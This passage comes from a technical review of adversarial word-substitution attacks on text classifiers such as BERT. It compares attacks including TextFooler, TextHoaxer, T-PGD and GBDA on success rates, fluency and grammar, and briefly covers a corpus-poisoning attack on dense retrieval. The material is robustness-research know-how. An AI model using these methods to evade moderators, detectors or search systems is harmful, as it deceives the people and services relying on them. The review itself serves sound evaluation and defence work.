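The same calculation gives 40% on IMDB and 36% on Yelp, where longer texts give more chances for an error. These rates don't account for whether the texts kept their meaning.

The correction may lower the success rate too much, because an attack with a grammar check could try another word if its first choice failed. It may also lower the rate too little, because LanguageTool missed most of the wrong verb forms in Chiang and Lee's test. MR is especially hard to check because its sentences are all in lower case with the punctuation split off, which Morris and colleagues say makes some of them difficult for LanguageTool to parse. If the true share of ungrammatical texts were twice the measured share, MR's corrected success rate would be about 38%.

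TFAdjusted's reported error rate of 0% therefore means that LanguageTool detected no new errors in its texts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) raises the problem that some adversarial examples may exist because of faults in the constraints. A search that tries many candidates against an imperfect check will tend to find errors that the check misses, so some of the remaining 10.6% may be failures of LanguageTool as much as of the victim model.

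### Better searches or looser limits

Jin and colleagues reported higher success for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for GeneticAttack, but the two attacks differed in both their search and their limits. Morris and colleagues separated the effect of the search from that of the limits by running both searches on MR under each set of limits.

| Limits | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
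|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Under the same quality limits, TextFooler lost its apparent advantage. GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the victim model. Changing the limits shifted attack success by more than 80 points, compared with less than 4 for changing the search.

The table also gives 91.1% for TextFooler, while the earlier comparison gives 86.6%. The lower figure matches the one derived from Jin and colleagues' own results. The two runs differ by more than the two searches do, which is a reason to give little weight to a gain of a few points between papers.

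Yoo and colleagues extended the comparison to more search methods and three sources of candidate words, each with its own constraints. When they attacked BERT on MR, the same greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of texts with neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, 59.4% with WordNet synonyms and 78.6% with words from HowNet, another dictionary of word meanings. The choice of search method mattered only when the constraints left enough candidates to choose from. Across methods, success rates ranged from 17.0% to 21.8% in the strict embedding space and from 48.8% to 82.4% with HowNet.

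### Are the limits too strict?

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that limits of this kind leave too little room for useful research. They counted the neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in the counter-fitted embeddings, which cover 65,713 tokens. The average token has 0.72 such neighbours. Tokens with at least one have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of the vocabulary can be replaced under this limit.

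If the words of a 20-word sentence were typical of that vocabulary, five or six of them would have a substitute. The sentence would then have roughly 1,200 possible versions instead of 10³⁴, before an attack checked part of speech or whole-sentence similarity.

Berger and colleagues also tested simple attacks that go through the words in random order. At each word, one attack takes the closest permitted neighbour, one takes the farthest and one picks at random. Each keeps the new word only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The results below are for MR. The looser setting has no quality checks but still limits replacements to each word's 50 nearest neighbours.

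| Choice of word | Success with strict limits | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour | 11.1% | 55.5% |
| Random neighbour | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% | 78.3% |
| Greedy search | 20.6% | 100% |

Without the strict limits, the attack success rate is 23 points lower when always taking the closest word than when always taking the farthest. Under strict limits, the three simple rules perform almost alike because there are so few words to choose from.

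The low success rates can therefore be read in two ways. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to word swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. Berger and colleagues call the same kind of model "very brittle", since choosing among about three very similar words is often enough to change its answer. An attack that fails because a sentence has no permitted substitutes doesn't show that the model would have withstood a good substitute.

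The 0.9 threshold also comes from people who judged word pairs without a sentence, so it probably discards good substitutes that suit only one context. A looser threshold for words and a better test of the whole sentence might allow more good texts, but the sentence encoders that Chiang and Lee tested were not reliable enough for that.

### Comparing quality when success rates differ

Comparing attacks by average text quality can be misleading if one succeeds more often than another. Including failed attempts tends to favour the weaker attack, because texts it barely changed score well. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate overlap and acceptability only for texts that misled the classifier.

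*TransFool* shows how large the effect can be. In that paper, an attack succeeds if the translation's BLEU score falls below half its original value. The table shows the similarity between original and altered sentences in English-to-French translation for TransFool and two earlier attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity, all sentences | Similarity, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
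| kNN | 36.5% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Over all sentences, kNN looks almost as good as TransFool. Among successes it is clearly worse, and Seq2Sick loses a quarter of its score.

Counting only successes creates a different bias, because a weak attack succeeds mainly on easy texts. Suppose 30 of 100 texts need one changed word and 70 need five. An attack that can change only one word succeeds on the 30 easy texts and averages one change. A second attack does equally well on those 30 and also succeeds on the other 70, so it averages 3.8 changes and looks worse.

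Guo and colleagues leave an attack out of the quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20% below the others. At the smallest query budget on MR, TextFooler succeeded on 13.7% of texts and LBA on 90.7%. TextFooler's successful texts had fewer changed words (11.4% against 14.0%) and higher similarity (0.885 against 0.848), so it would have looked like the better attack on quality alone.

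The exclusion is reasonable in that case, but any fixed cut-off leaves some bias. On Yelp, with the largest budget, TextFooler succeeded on 80.1% of texts and LBA on 99.6%. TextFooler falls just inside the cut-off, so it stays in the comparison and may still benefit from easier texts. The comparison among LBA and the four closest competing methods is more reliable, because all five start with the same method of finding a misleading text and have identical success rates.

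Another solution is to tune the attacks to the same strength before comparing their texts, as Xu and colleagues did and as *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* does. This isn't always possible. Changing a single word with HotFlip lowered one classifier's accuracy to 81.5%, so Xu and colleagues could not compare HotFlip with other attacks at 90% accuracy. Even at equal success rates, two attacks may succeed on different texts. Scoring them only on texts where both succeed would remove that difference, but it would leave out the hardest texts.

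The choice of starting texts can also affect the measured success rate. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that the usual sample of about 1,000 correctly classified texts may introduce selection bias. Even a random sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about two percentage points around a success rate of 10.6%.

### When fluency matters

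The right limits depend on what the attack is for. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, notes that texts with invalid words or faulty syntax are unlikely to work against a real system because people and grammar checkers can easily spot them. It accepts such texts only for making models more robust. By that standard, the relevant success rate for an attacker who has to get past a human moderator is TFAdjusted's 10.6% rather than TextFooler's 86.6%.

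Real attackers don't always write well. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) recommends basing the rules on a realistic threat, such as that of spammers who deliberately misspell words that filters associate with spam. A grammar constraint would exclude this attack from a test, even though spammers use it. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) questions whether robustness to rare, unnatural text is generally a good guide to how models perform in realistic use. It makes an exception for attackers with enough motive to look for rare cases, such as people trying to get fake news past a detector.

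Some ungrammatical text comes from ordinary users. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) includes a test that changes the inflections of words to check whether a model trained on standard English discriminates against speakers of other varieties. The test deliberately breaks the rules of standard grammar, so penalizing those errors would defeat its purpose.

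Developers who test a model before release may also care more about finding as many weaknesses as possible than about realistic wording. Singh and colleagues recommend their attack, GAversary, for security evaluations in fields such as finance, law and medicine.

The benefit of training on odd texts is less clear. Morris and colleagues obtained 7,382 adversarial texts with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted from 9,595 MR training sentences, then added each set to the training data. Accuracy on normal sentences fell slightly with TextFooler's texts and rose slightly with TFAdjusted's. Neither set made the model significantly more robust to the two attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain in robustness, but results varied considerably between training runs, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the gain may have come from a single lucky run.

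Even a tester who accepts bad grammar needs the original labels to remain correct for the altered texts, or the success rate will overstate the model's weakness.

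## Restricting the perturbation before rounding

The quality limits described so far reject bad texts after an attack has built them. An attack can also restrict the perturbation before rounding, so that it changes fewer words or points toward suitable replacements. Some methods for doing this come from research on training classifiers, where nobody needs to read the altered text, so their results are limited evidence about fluency.

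### Pointing the perturbation at real words

In adversarial training, a classifier learns from perturbed examples as well as normal ones. The plain version for text adds a perturbation along the gradient to the word embeddings and never turns the result back into words. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, wanted people to be able to see what such a perturbation does. Their method, iAdvT-Text, builds it entirely from directions that lead to existing words. For a word w and another word wₖ, the direction is

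uₖ = (e(wₖ) − e(w)) / ‖e(wₖ) − e(w)‖

and the perturbation is a weighted sum of K such directions:

d = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_K u_K

To save computation, Sato and colleagues use only the 10 nearest neighbours of each word. Each weight is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the weights are scaled so that the vector of all weights in the text has length ε. At the unperturbed word, the slope for neighbour k is ∇L · uₖ. A neighbour therefore gets a large weight if the loss rises steeply in its direction, however far away it is.

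To produce a text, Sato and colleagues find the word with the largest perturbation and replace it with the neighbour that has the largest weight. This method compares directions rather than distances, so it isn't strictly rounding. In the earlier film example, where the gradient was (0.3, 1), "films" and "movie" get weights in the ratio 0.3 to 1, so the text becomes "The movie is slow", even when the perturbation is so short that rounding would return "film". With a gradient of (1, 0.3), the same rule gives "The films is slow".

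The iAdvT-Text perturbations are easier to interpret. In a sentence by a learner of English who had written "practise" instead of "play", the iAdvT-Text perturbation pointed to "play", while the plain perturbation pointed to "UNFORTUNETELY". However, Sato and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary to interpret the plain perturbation and only 10 neighbours to interpret their own. The cosine between a plain perturbation and uₖ is ∇L · uₖ / ‖∇L‖, so it ranks the neighbours in the same order as the slopes above. Much of the improvement may therefore come from searching fewer words.

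A perturbation that people can interpret may still produce a bad sentence. In one film review, the opening words "The essence of this film" became "The essence from THIS film", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. In another, "this sorry movie" became "that sorry movie", which is good English and also caused a misclassification. Nothing in the method favours the grammatical replacement over the ungrammatical one. In a third review, the perturbation for "better" pointed to "worse". This is useful to a researcher because it indicates that the correct label may have changed, but an attacker who has to preserve the review's opinion cannot use the replacement.

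Two more outputs come from attacks on a classifier that detects grammatical errors. "Having choose such good places" became "having choosing such good places", and "satisfied about it" became "satisfied more it". The classifier flagged the original errors but accepted the new ones. The new words are also ungrammatical, so the correct label has not changed.

### Fewer words and one neighbour each

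Barham and Feizi (2019) note in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* that iAdvT-Text allows negative weights, so the weighted sum can also point away from a neighbour. Suppose the directions to two neighbours are at right angles, with weights of 0.2 and −0.9. The text will show the first neighbour, although the perturbation is mostly a move away from the second.

Barham and Feizi's sparse method gives each perturbation a single neighbour:

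1. It calculates a plain perturbation rᵢ for every word in the text.
2. It keeps the longest perturbations and sets the rest to zero. In the main experiment it kept a quarter of them.
3. For each remaining word, it takes the 15 nearest neighbours and finds the direction u* that has the highest cosine similarity to rᵢ.
4. It keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along this direction, (rᵢ · u*)u*.

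The new vector lies on the straight line through the word and its neighbour. If the step is towards the neighbour, replacing the word with that neighbour lengthens the step without changing its direction, so to a first approximation the real word also raises the loss. This removes one cause of rounding error. However, if all 15 directions point against rᵢ, the product rᵢ · u* is negative, and the formula moves the vector away from the neighbour that will appear in the text.

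The steps are still often too short. With the settings that worked best for training, the vectors from all three methods tended to stay closer to the original word than to any other. They did not meet the half-distance condition, so rounding would have returned the original review. Barham and Feizi therefore chose the neighbour that each vector had moved towards, as Sato and colleagues did.

They judged the results with a language model trained on IMDB reviews:

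| Method | Average perplexity per word | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 117.93 | – |
| Plain perturbation | 122.53 | 4.60 |
| iAdvT-Text | 123.86 | 5.93 |
| Sparse method | 119.02 | 1.09 |

The sparse method's perplexity increase is 24% of the plain method's, and it perturbs 25% of the words. The increase per perturbed word is therefore about the same for both, so the sparse method's lower perplexity may come almost entirely from leaving the other words unchanged. This comparison is slightly unfair to the sparse method, because it keeps only the longest perturbations and starts from a step five times as large.

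These averages can hide serious faults. The test reviews average about 236 words, and at that length an increase from 117.93 to 119.02 makes the whole review about nine times less probable. The cause could be one slightly odd word in every review, or a word 1,000 times less probable than the original in about one review in three, with no change to the others. Some replacements may also be more predictable than the original words, which would offset bad ones. A quarter of 236 words is 59, which is more than the "few words" mentioned in the paper's abstract.

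The figures also probably don't describe readable text. Barham and Feizi don't specify whether the language model scored the replacement words or the shifted vectors, but the vectors are more likely. The plain method perturbs every word, so turning all of its perturbations into words would replace almost the whole review, and perplexity would surely rise by more than 4%. If the model did score the vectors, the table shows that the sparse method disturbs them less, which is relevant to training but is weak evidence about the grammar of the altered reviews. The printed examples are better evidence of grammar, and Barham and Feizi describe the sparse method's texts as "relatively grammatical" compared with the others.

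### Staying between the allowed words

Later research on defences restricts the vector further. ASCC, the method in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021), keeps it inside the convex hull of the allowed substitutes' embeddings, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

 Every point in this region is a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1.

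*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) also controls how close the point tends to be to a real word. If one word has weight α and no allowed word is further than R from it, the point lies within (1 − α)R of that word. With α = 0.9 and R = 2, rounding the point to that word moves it by at most 0.2. This limits the rounding error, but the region for each word depends only on its list of substitutes, not on the sentence.

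### TextHoaxer

TextHoaxer uses perturbations to produce actual text. Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022) designed it for an attacker who sees only the victim model's label and can submit a limited number of texts. It first replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes, then tries to bring this heavily altered text closer to the original.

The difference between the two texts is a perturbation matrix P with one row, dᵢ, for each word. An unchanged word has a row of zeros. TextHoaxer looks for the matrix that minimizes

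−λ₁ · sim(x, x′) + λ₂ · Σ‖dᵢ‖² + λ₃ · Σ|γᵢ|

while the label stays wrong. The first term rewards sentence similarity, as measured by a sentence encoder. The second penalizes large changes to individual words. In the third, γᵢ is the magnitude of dᵢ, and the penalty pushes many of these magnitudes to zero so that fewer words change. Ye and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The attacker can't compute a gradient from labels alone, so TextHoaxer estimates a direction by trial. It adds a random change to the matrix, converts the result to words, and checks whether sentence similarity has risen or fallen. At each position it picks the nearest word from that position's synonym set, which includes the original word, so a string like "TahitiNut" can't appear unless it is in the set.

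TextHoaxer handles rounding error well because it submits real text to the victim model during the search, so a perturbation that works only on vectors doesn't count as a success. Rounding also helps undo needless changes. Taken alone, the size penalty shortens each row of the perturbation by 6% per step. After 12 steps, a row that began at a substitute would be less than half its original length, and rounding would restore the original word.

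The chosen word may still not fit its context. In the film example, the last two terms add 0.2 for "films" and 0.6 for the more distant "movie", so "The movie is slow" scores better only if its sentence similarity is at least 0.4 higher. That is unlikely, because encoders tend to rate other forms of the same word as very similar.

Two of the four examples that Ye and colleagues print contain this kind of error, where the new word clashes with a word that the attack did not change. Replacing "intense" with "ponderous" gives "An ponderous and effective film", and replacing "explorers" with "colonist" puts a singular noun after "a group of victorian arctic".

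With 1,000 queries per text, TextHoaxer changed 11.9% of the words in short film reviews, against 14.5% for the next best method, and its sentence similarity was 67.3% against 62.5%. All the methods started from the same random texts, so their success rates were equal. But people who ranked six attacks by similarity to the original hardly saw a difference. TextHoaxer's average rank was 3.39, tied with the next best method, and the worst attack averaged 3.67, while random ranking would give about 3.5. Ye and colleagues didn't ask them about grammar.

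Guo and colleagues later measured TextHoaxer's fluency. These are their results for Yelp reviews with BERT as the victim model:

| Queries allowed | Words changed | Increase in grammar errors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17.2% | 2.25% | 198.8 |
| 400 | 13.7% | 1.64% | 173.7 |
| 600 | 11.3% | 1.40% | 140.0 |

More queries let the attack restore more of the original words, which improves fluency. *TextHacker* (2022) reports a similar result on IMDB, where 5.1% of the words remained changed after 2,000 queries and grammar errors increased by 0.6%.

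With few queries, the text can be very hard to read. In a sentence about a spy film, TextHoaxer changed "manages to escape the shackles of its own" to "manages to eloped the cuffed of its singly". At the smallest query budgets, GPT-4o rated between 14% and 47% of TextHoaxer's texts as fully understood, depending on the dataset. Guo and colleagues give no such figure for the original texts, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty the attack caused.

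### Following the decision boundary

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, apply DeepFool to the vector for the whole text instead of the vectors for single words. Their attack needs access to the model's internals. It picks the word whose removal most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label and collects its synonyms from WordNet. DeepFool then finds the point b on the decision boundary nearest to the text's vector v. For each synonym, the attack puts the word into the text, computes the new text vector v′, and measures how far the change has moved towards the boundary:

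p = (v′ − v) · (b − v) / ‖b − v‖

It keeps the synonym with the largest p, or the original word if every p is negative. If the label hasn't changed, it finds a new boundary point and moves to the next word. With a flat boundary, the label changes when p exceeds ‖b − v‖. In one film review, replacing "great" with "smashing" cut the distance to the boundary from 1.56 to 0.01, and replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" moved the text across it.

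The attack compares the effects of real words instead of rounding the boundary point to a word, so it avoids the usual kind of rounding error. The encoder processes each synonym in its sentence, but the attack uses that context only to determine which word brings the classifier closest to a mistake. It will therefore choose an ungrammatical synonym over a grammatical one if it moves the vector further.

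On IMDB, the attack misled two older kinds of neural network on 96.1% and 99.1% of reviews and changed about 3% of the words. On short news items, it succeeded 87% of the time and changed about 15% of the words. Meng and Wattenhofer conclude that the changes are hard for people to recognize, but their ratings support this better for reviews than for news. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified each text. The average rose from 2.59 to 3.14 for reviews and from 2.18 to 3.16 for news. The share of correct labels fell by 2 percentage points for reviews and by 9 for news.

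The method applies to embeddings that don't depend on context, so it doesn't cover BERT. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, built a separate word-level attack and trained BERT on the examples it created, which made BERT more robust to four other attacks.

### What a smaller number of changes can fix

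Changing fewer words mainly prevents new words from clashing with each other. If an attack changes a fraction q of the words, chosen at random, both words are new in about q² of neighbouring pairs, which is about 6% when a quarter of the words change and 1.4% when 12% do. But nearly every new word still has an unchanged neighbour that it may not fit, as when "ponderous" follows an unchanged "An".

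Aiming for few changes can work against fluency. While tuning their attack, LBA, Guo and colleagues tried different weights for its quality measures. Compared with equal weights, favouring similarity and few changes lowered the share of changed words from 14.2% to 13.7% but raised perplexity from 228 to 252. Favouring fluency changed 15.5% of the words and lowered perplexity to 189. One explanation is that when an attack replaces fewer words, each replacement must affect the classifier more, and odd words may do this best. The final weights improved both figures over equal weights, so the two goals don't always conflict.

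High sentence similarity doesn't guarantee fluency either. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on Yelp reviews with a limit of 100 queries. TextHoaxer and TextHacker had the same average similarity, 99.4%, but TextHoaxer had the highest grammatical error rate of the six, 0.73, and TextHacker had the lowest, 0.27.

As a more direct remedy, Barham and Feizi suggested that future work train a language model on reviews with each label and add its score to the gradient, so that the perturbation would lower the classifier's confidence while keeping the text probable for its original label. They mainly wanted to preserve the label, but the score would also reflect how words combine. However, it would apply to the vectors before the attack rounds them to words, so rounding to a distant word could undo the benefit.

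## Using a language model to choose the words

Barham and Feizi suggested using a language-model score to guide the vectors, but their attack would still choose the words by rounding. Other attacks use a language model to choose the words. The model can propose replacements, turn perturbed vectors back into text, score finished texts, or write new sentences. All four methods take the surrounding words into account, but each takes more computing time, succeeds less often or gives less control over the meaning.

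### Candidates from a masked language model

A masked language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability at each position in a text. An attack can use the most probable words as its candidate set.

The attacks differ in whether they hide the original word first. BAE and CLARE hide it, so the language model has only the gap and its surroundings to go by. *BERT-ATTACK* leaves the word visible while BERT makes its suggestions. The paper explains this with the sentence "I like the cat." If the attack hid "cat", "dog" would be just as fluent, so BERT would have no reason to prefer words related to "cat". BERT-ATTACK does hide words in an earlier step, but only to find out which ones matter to the victim model:

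1. It hides each word in turn and measures how far the victim model's score for the correct label falls. It selects a fixed percentage of the words, those with the largest falls.
2. It runs BERT once on the unaltered text and keeps the K most probable words at every position.
3. It removes very common words from these candidates. For sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.
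4. Starting with the most important word, it tries each candidate on the victim model. It stops if the label changes. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves to the next word.

Because BERT runs only once, most of the computation comes from queries to the victim model. On Yelp reviews, BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 273 queries per text, compared with 743 for TextFooler. It lowered the classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler lowered it to 6.6% by changing 12.8%.

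The single run also means that BERT makes all its suggestions from the original sentence, so they don't reflect the attack's other changes. Two replacements can still clash, as "films" and "seems" do. Hiding the word requires running the language model again at each position, which takes longer, but each new run can include the replacements made so far.

Hiding the word also removes the best clue to the sentence's original meaning. BERT-ATTACK leaves the word visible and filters out antonyms, which could explain why its reviews kept their label more often than BAE's and CLARE's in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Its single run could explain some of the grammar errors it added, though the attacks differ in other ways too.

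Rare words cause a separate problem, because BERT splits them into pieces. For a word with t pieces, BERT-ATTACK combines the K suggestions for each piece and ranks the Kᵗ combinations by perplexity. Three pieces with 50 suggestions each give 125,000 combinations, many of which are not words. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) includes a sentence in which BERT-ATTACK changed the surname "frevert" to "frucg".

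### Decoding perturbed hidden states

A language model can also replace the rounding step. In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented T-PGD, a text version of projected gradient descent, which is an image attack that takes many small steps along the gradient. The attacker trains a separate BERT classifier on similar data and calculates all gradients on it, so the victim model only has to return labels.

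Yuan and colleagues divide this local classifier into three parts:

f(x) = f₂(f₁(f₀(x)))

Here f₀ looks up the embeddings e, f₁ is the first m layers of the network, and f₂ is the rest. Each layer of BERT passes information between positions, so the hidden states h = f₁(e) reflect the whole sentence. T-PGD turns them into words with the part of BERT that normally predicts masked words. This part scores every vocabulary entry at every position by computing hAᵀ + b, where A and b are learned parameters. T-PGD then picks the highest-scoring entry at each position.

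The attack works as follows:

1. It hides one randomly chosen word, looks up the embeddings, and adds a small random perturbation.
2. It runs the perturbed embeddings through the first m layers and decodes the hidden states into a text.
3. It measures the text's similarity to the original with a sentence encoder. It queries the victim model only if the text is new and more similar to the original than any text it has already tried.
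4. It stops if the label changes, the similarity is above a threshold, and no replacement is an antonym of the original word.
5. Otherwise it calculates the gradient g of the loss with respect to the perturbation δ, updates δ, and returns to step 2.

The update rule is

δᵢ = Proj(δᵢ₋₁ + α g / ‖g‖)

Dividing by ‖g‖ gives every step the same length, α. "Proj" resets the perturbation if its length exceeds a limit ε. As printed, the algorithm adds each δ to the embeddings left by the previous step, so ε limits the length of each step but not the total distance.

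T-PGD continues from the perturbed vectors, not from the embeddings of the decoded words, so small steps can add up until a different word has the highest score. Rounding to a word after every step would erase any step too small to change the word.

The loss has two parts:

L = L₁ + βL₂

L₁ measures how wrong the local classifier is about the correct label. L₂, the reconstruction loss, measures how badly the decoder recovers the original text. Each step of the attack moves in the direction that raises L, and because β is negative, this tends to raise L₁ and lower L₂. Lowering L₂ favors the original words rather than fluent words in general, so it helps fluency only because the original was presumably fluent.

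Yuan and colleagues tested what happens without the reconstruction loss on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences:

| Victim model | Reconstruction loss | Success | Similarity | Added grammar errors | Perplexity figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | 97.0% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 343.65 |
| BERT | No | 100% | 0.79 | 1.45 | 875.64 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 94.8% | 0.89 | 0.63 | 302.70 |
| RoBERTa | No | 100% | 0.84 | 1.36 | 466.56 |

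The last column is labeled perplexity in this comparison, but the same values appear elsewhere in the paper as increases over the original text, which is probably what they are. Against BERT, the reconstruction loss lowered the success rate by three percentage points and cut the rise in perplexity by about 60%. As the loss was given more weight, the success rate kept falling, while similarity first rose and then fell.

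Choosing the layer involves a similar trade-off. Decoding from a later layer keeps the text closer to the original but misleads the victim model less often. Yuan and colleagues used layer 7, 10 or 11, depending on the dataset.

The gradient matters too. Replacing it with random noise of the same mean and variance reduced success against BERT to 47.5% and similarity to 0.79. The attack still succeeded almost half the time with noise that contains no information about the classifier, so the decoder must introduce many damaging word changes by itself.

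Human judges rated T-PGD's sentences only slightly higher than BERT-ATTACK's for grammar and fluency. Three judges scored 100 original sentences and 100 from each attack on a five-point scale. T-PGD averaged 3.52, BERT-ATTACK 3.41 and the originals 4.63, so T-PGD closed about a tenth of the gap between BERT-ATTACK and the originals. T-PGD did better at preserving the label. The judges chose the correct label for 68% of its sentences, 48% of BERT-ATTACK's and 92% of the originals.

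The decoder still makes mistakes in the printed examples. "The movie bounces all over the map" became "the movie bounce & all over & map". In a news item, "ipod owners can download" became "dar norman can reach". The hidden states carry context, but the decoder picks the highest-scoring word at each position separately, regardless of the words it picks elsewhere.

Yuan and colleagues report that T-PGD did better on longer texts, with the fewest grammar errors and the lowest perplexity of the attacks they compared, but their own figures only partly support this. For news items with BERT as the victim model, T-PGD raised perplexity by 625, the most of the six attacks. It also needs more queries than some of its rivals. Against another classifier on SST-2, it used 211 per sentence and BERT-ATTACK used 67, but BERT-ATTACK needs the victim model's scores, while T-PGD needs only its labels. A shorter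 search cut T-PGD's queries to 90 and still succeeded on 89.3% of sentences.

### A decoder trained for the purpose

T-PGD uses a decoder that BERT learned for filling gaps in text. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, trained a decoder specifically to turn vectors back into text. They attack dense retrieval, a kind of search that compares the vectors of queries and documents, by planting useless documents that rank highly.

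The decoder, called a reconstruction model, was trained on about 8.8 million web passages. It predicts each token from the vector that a search model computes for that token in context. It recovered between 97.8% and 99.2% of tokens in passages from a different collection, depending on the search model.

For each document, the attack then trains a small network φ that changes the document's vectors e. It minimizes

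mean of (φ(e) − e)² − min(C, 5)

C measures how badly the decoded text matches the original tokens. The first term keeps the vectors close to the original's, so the new document ranks about as well. The second term rewards different words, up to a cap of 5. Without the cap, the two terms conflicted and training was unstable.

On six datasets, the resulting documents had an average perplexity between 159 and 522. A word-swapping attack based on HotFlip produced documents with averages between 6,033 and 59,469, and took several times as long on most datasets. The far lower perplexity did not make the text meaningful. Li and colleagues describe their own documents as "nonsensical", which suits their purpose because they want the reader to find the document useless.

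Their test with random noise is useful for judging decoders in general, because a decoder can be 99% accurate on vectors from real text and still produce gibberish from other vectors. When they added noise to the vectors in place of the trained changes, the same decoder produced text with an average perplexity between 2,533 and 4,496.

### Putting fluency into the objective

An attack can measure fluency during the search and try to improve it, rather than rely on a decoder to produce it. This is hard to do with gradients because perplexity is defined for a text made of whole words, while gradients require a continuous variable.

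GBDA, an attack from 2021, gets around this by optimizing probabilities. For each position i it keeps a list πᵢ with one probability for every token v in the vocabulary. It gives the models a blend of embeddings instead of a single one:

ēᵢ = Σ πᵢ(v) · e(v)

GBDA then minimizes the sum of three terms: the attack loss, a penalty for moving away from the original meaning, and a fluency term

F = −Σᵢ Σᵥ πᵢ(v) · ln p(v | ē₁, …, ēᵢ₋₁)

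Here p comes from a left-to-right language model. If every πᵢ gives all its probability to one token, exp(F/n) is the ordinary perplexity of a text with n tokens. F changes smoothly between those extremes, so its gradient shows which probabilities to raise. During the search, GBDA uses random samples that lie close to single tokens. At the end, it draws real texts from the probabilities and tests them on the victim model.

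The fluency term depends on the words before each position, so it can penalize a singular verb after a plural noun. But GBDA draws the word at each position independently. If the search ends with equal probabilities for "film" and "films", and for "seemed" and "seems", a quarter of the texts it draws will contain "films seems". The problem disappears only if the search puts nearly all the probability on one word at each position.

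Yuan and colleagues included GBDA in their comparison. These are the results for SST-2 with BERT as the victim model:

| Attack | Success | Similarity | Added grammar errors | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.4% | 0.81 | 0.33 | 480 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 90.4% | 0.81 | 0.51 | 379 |
| GBDA | 57.2% | 0.64 | 0.42 | 186 |
| T-PGD | 97.0% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 344 |

GBDA has by far the smallest increase in perplexity and by far the lowest similarity to the original sentences. Against another classifier, it changed 45% of the words, while T-PGD changed 15%. An attack that may replace nearly half of a sentence can make it predictable by changing what it says. T-PGD's sentences are the closest to the originals but have the most added grammar errors.

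### Sampling word changes by quality

LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, also scores fluency during the search, but it works with real words throughout and needs only labels from the victim model. Like TextHoaxer, it starts from a text full of random synonyms that already misleads the victim model, then improves it:

1. It picks one of the changed positions at random and puts in another synonym.
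2. It calculates a score for the new text and compares it with the score of the current one.
3. It accepts or rejects the new text partly by chance, with better odds for a better score.
4. If it accepts the text, it queries the victim model. If the label is still wrong, it also tries to restore original words.

The score is A × Q. Q is the weighted sum of similarity, number of changes, grammar and perplexity described earlier. A estimates how useful the chosen position is for the attack, based on how often that position had been changed when the label flipped. The probability of acceptance depends on the ratio of the proposed text's score to the current text's, with an adjustment that favours moves toward greater similarity. The search occasionally accepts a worse text, which lets it leave a dead end, and it can change the same position again later.

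The grammar part of the score gives full marks to any text with no more errors than the current text, so it doesn't reward removing errors that the random start introduced. As printed, the perplexity part increases with perplexity and has a positive weight, which would reward less predictable text. This is probably a misprint, since raising the weights for fluency lowered perplexity in the tuning experiments.

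With the smallest budgets, 50 to 400 queries per text, LBA clearly beat the other label-only attacks. The table compares it with TextHoaxer, which had the lowest perplexity of the others. GPT-4o judged whether each text was fully understandable.

| Texts | Perplexity, TextHoaxer | Perplexity, LBA | Fully understood, TextHoaxer | Fully understood, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 304.2 | 209.3 | 34.5% | 38.0% |
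| AG News | 475.2 | 292.5 | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 198.8 | 105.2 | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 175.7 | 90.0 | 46.9% | 68.0% |

LBA also changed fewer words (8.2% instead of 17.2% on Yelp, for example) and added fewer grammar errors on all four datasets. A large fall in perplexity did not always make the texts much easier to understand. On AG News, perplexity fell by 38%, but the share of fully understood texts rose by less than two points. The share rose most on IMDB, by 21 points, probably because LBA left about 96% of each review unchanged.

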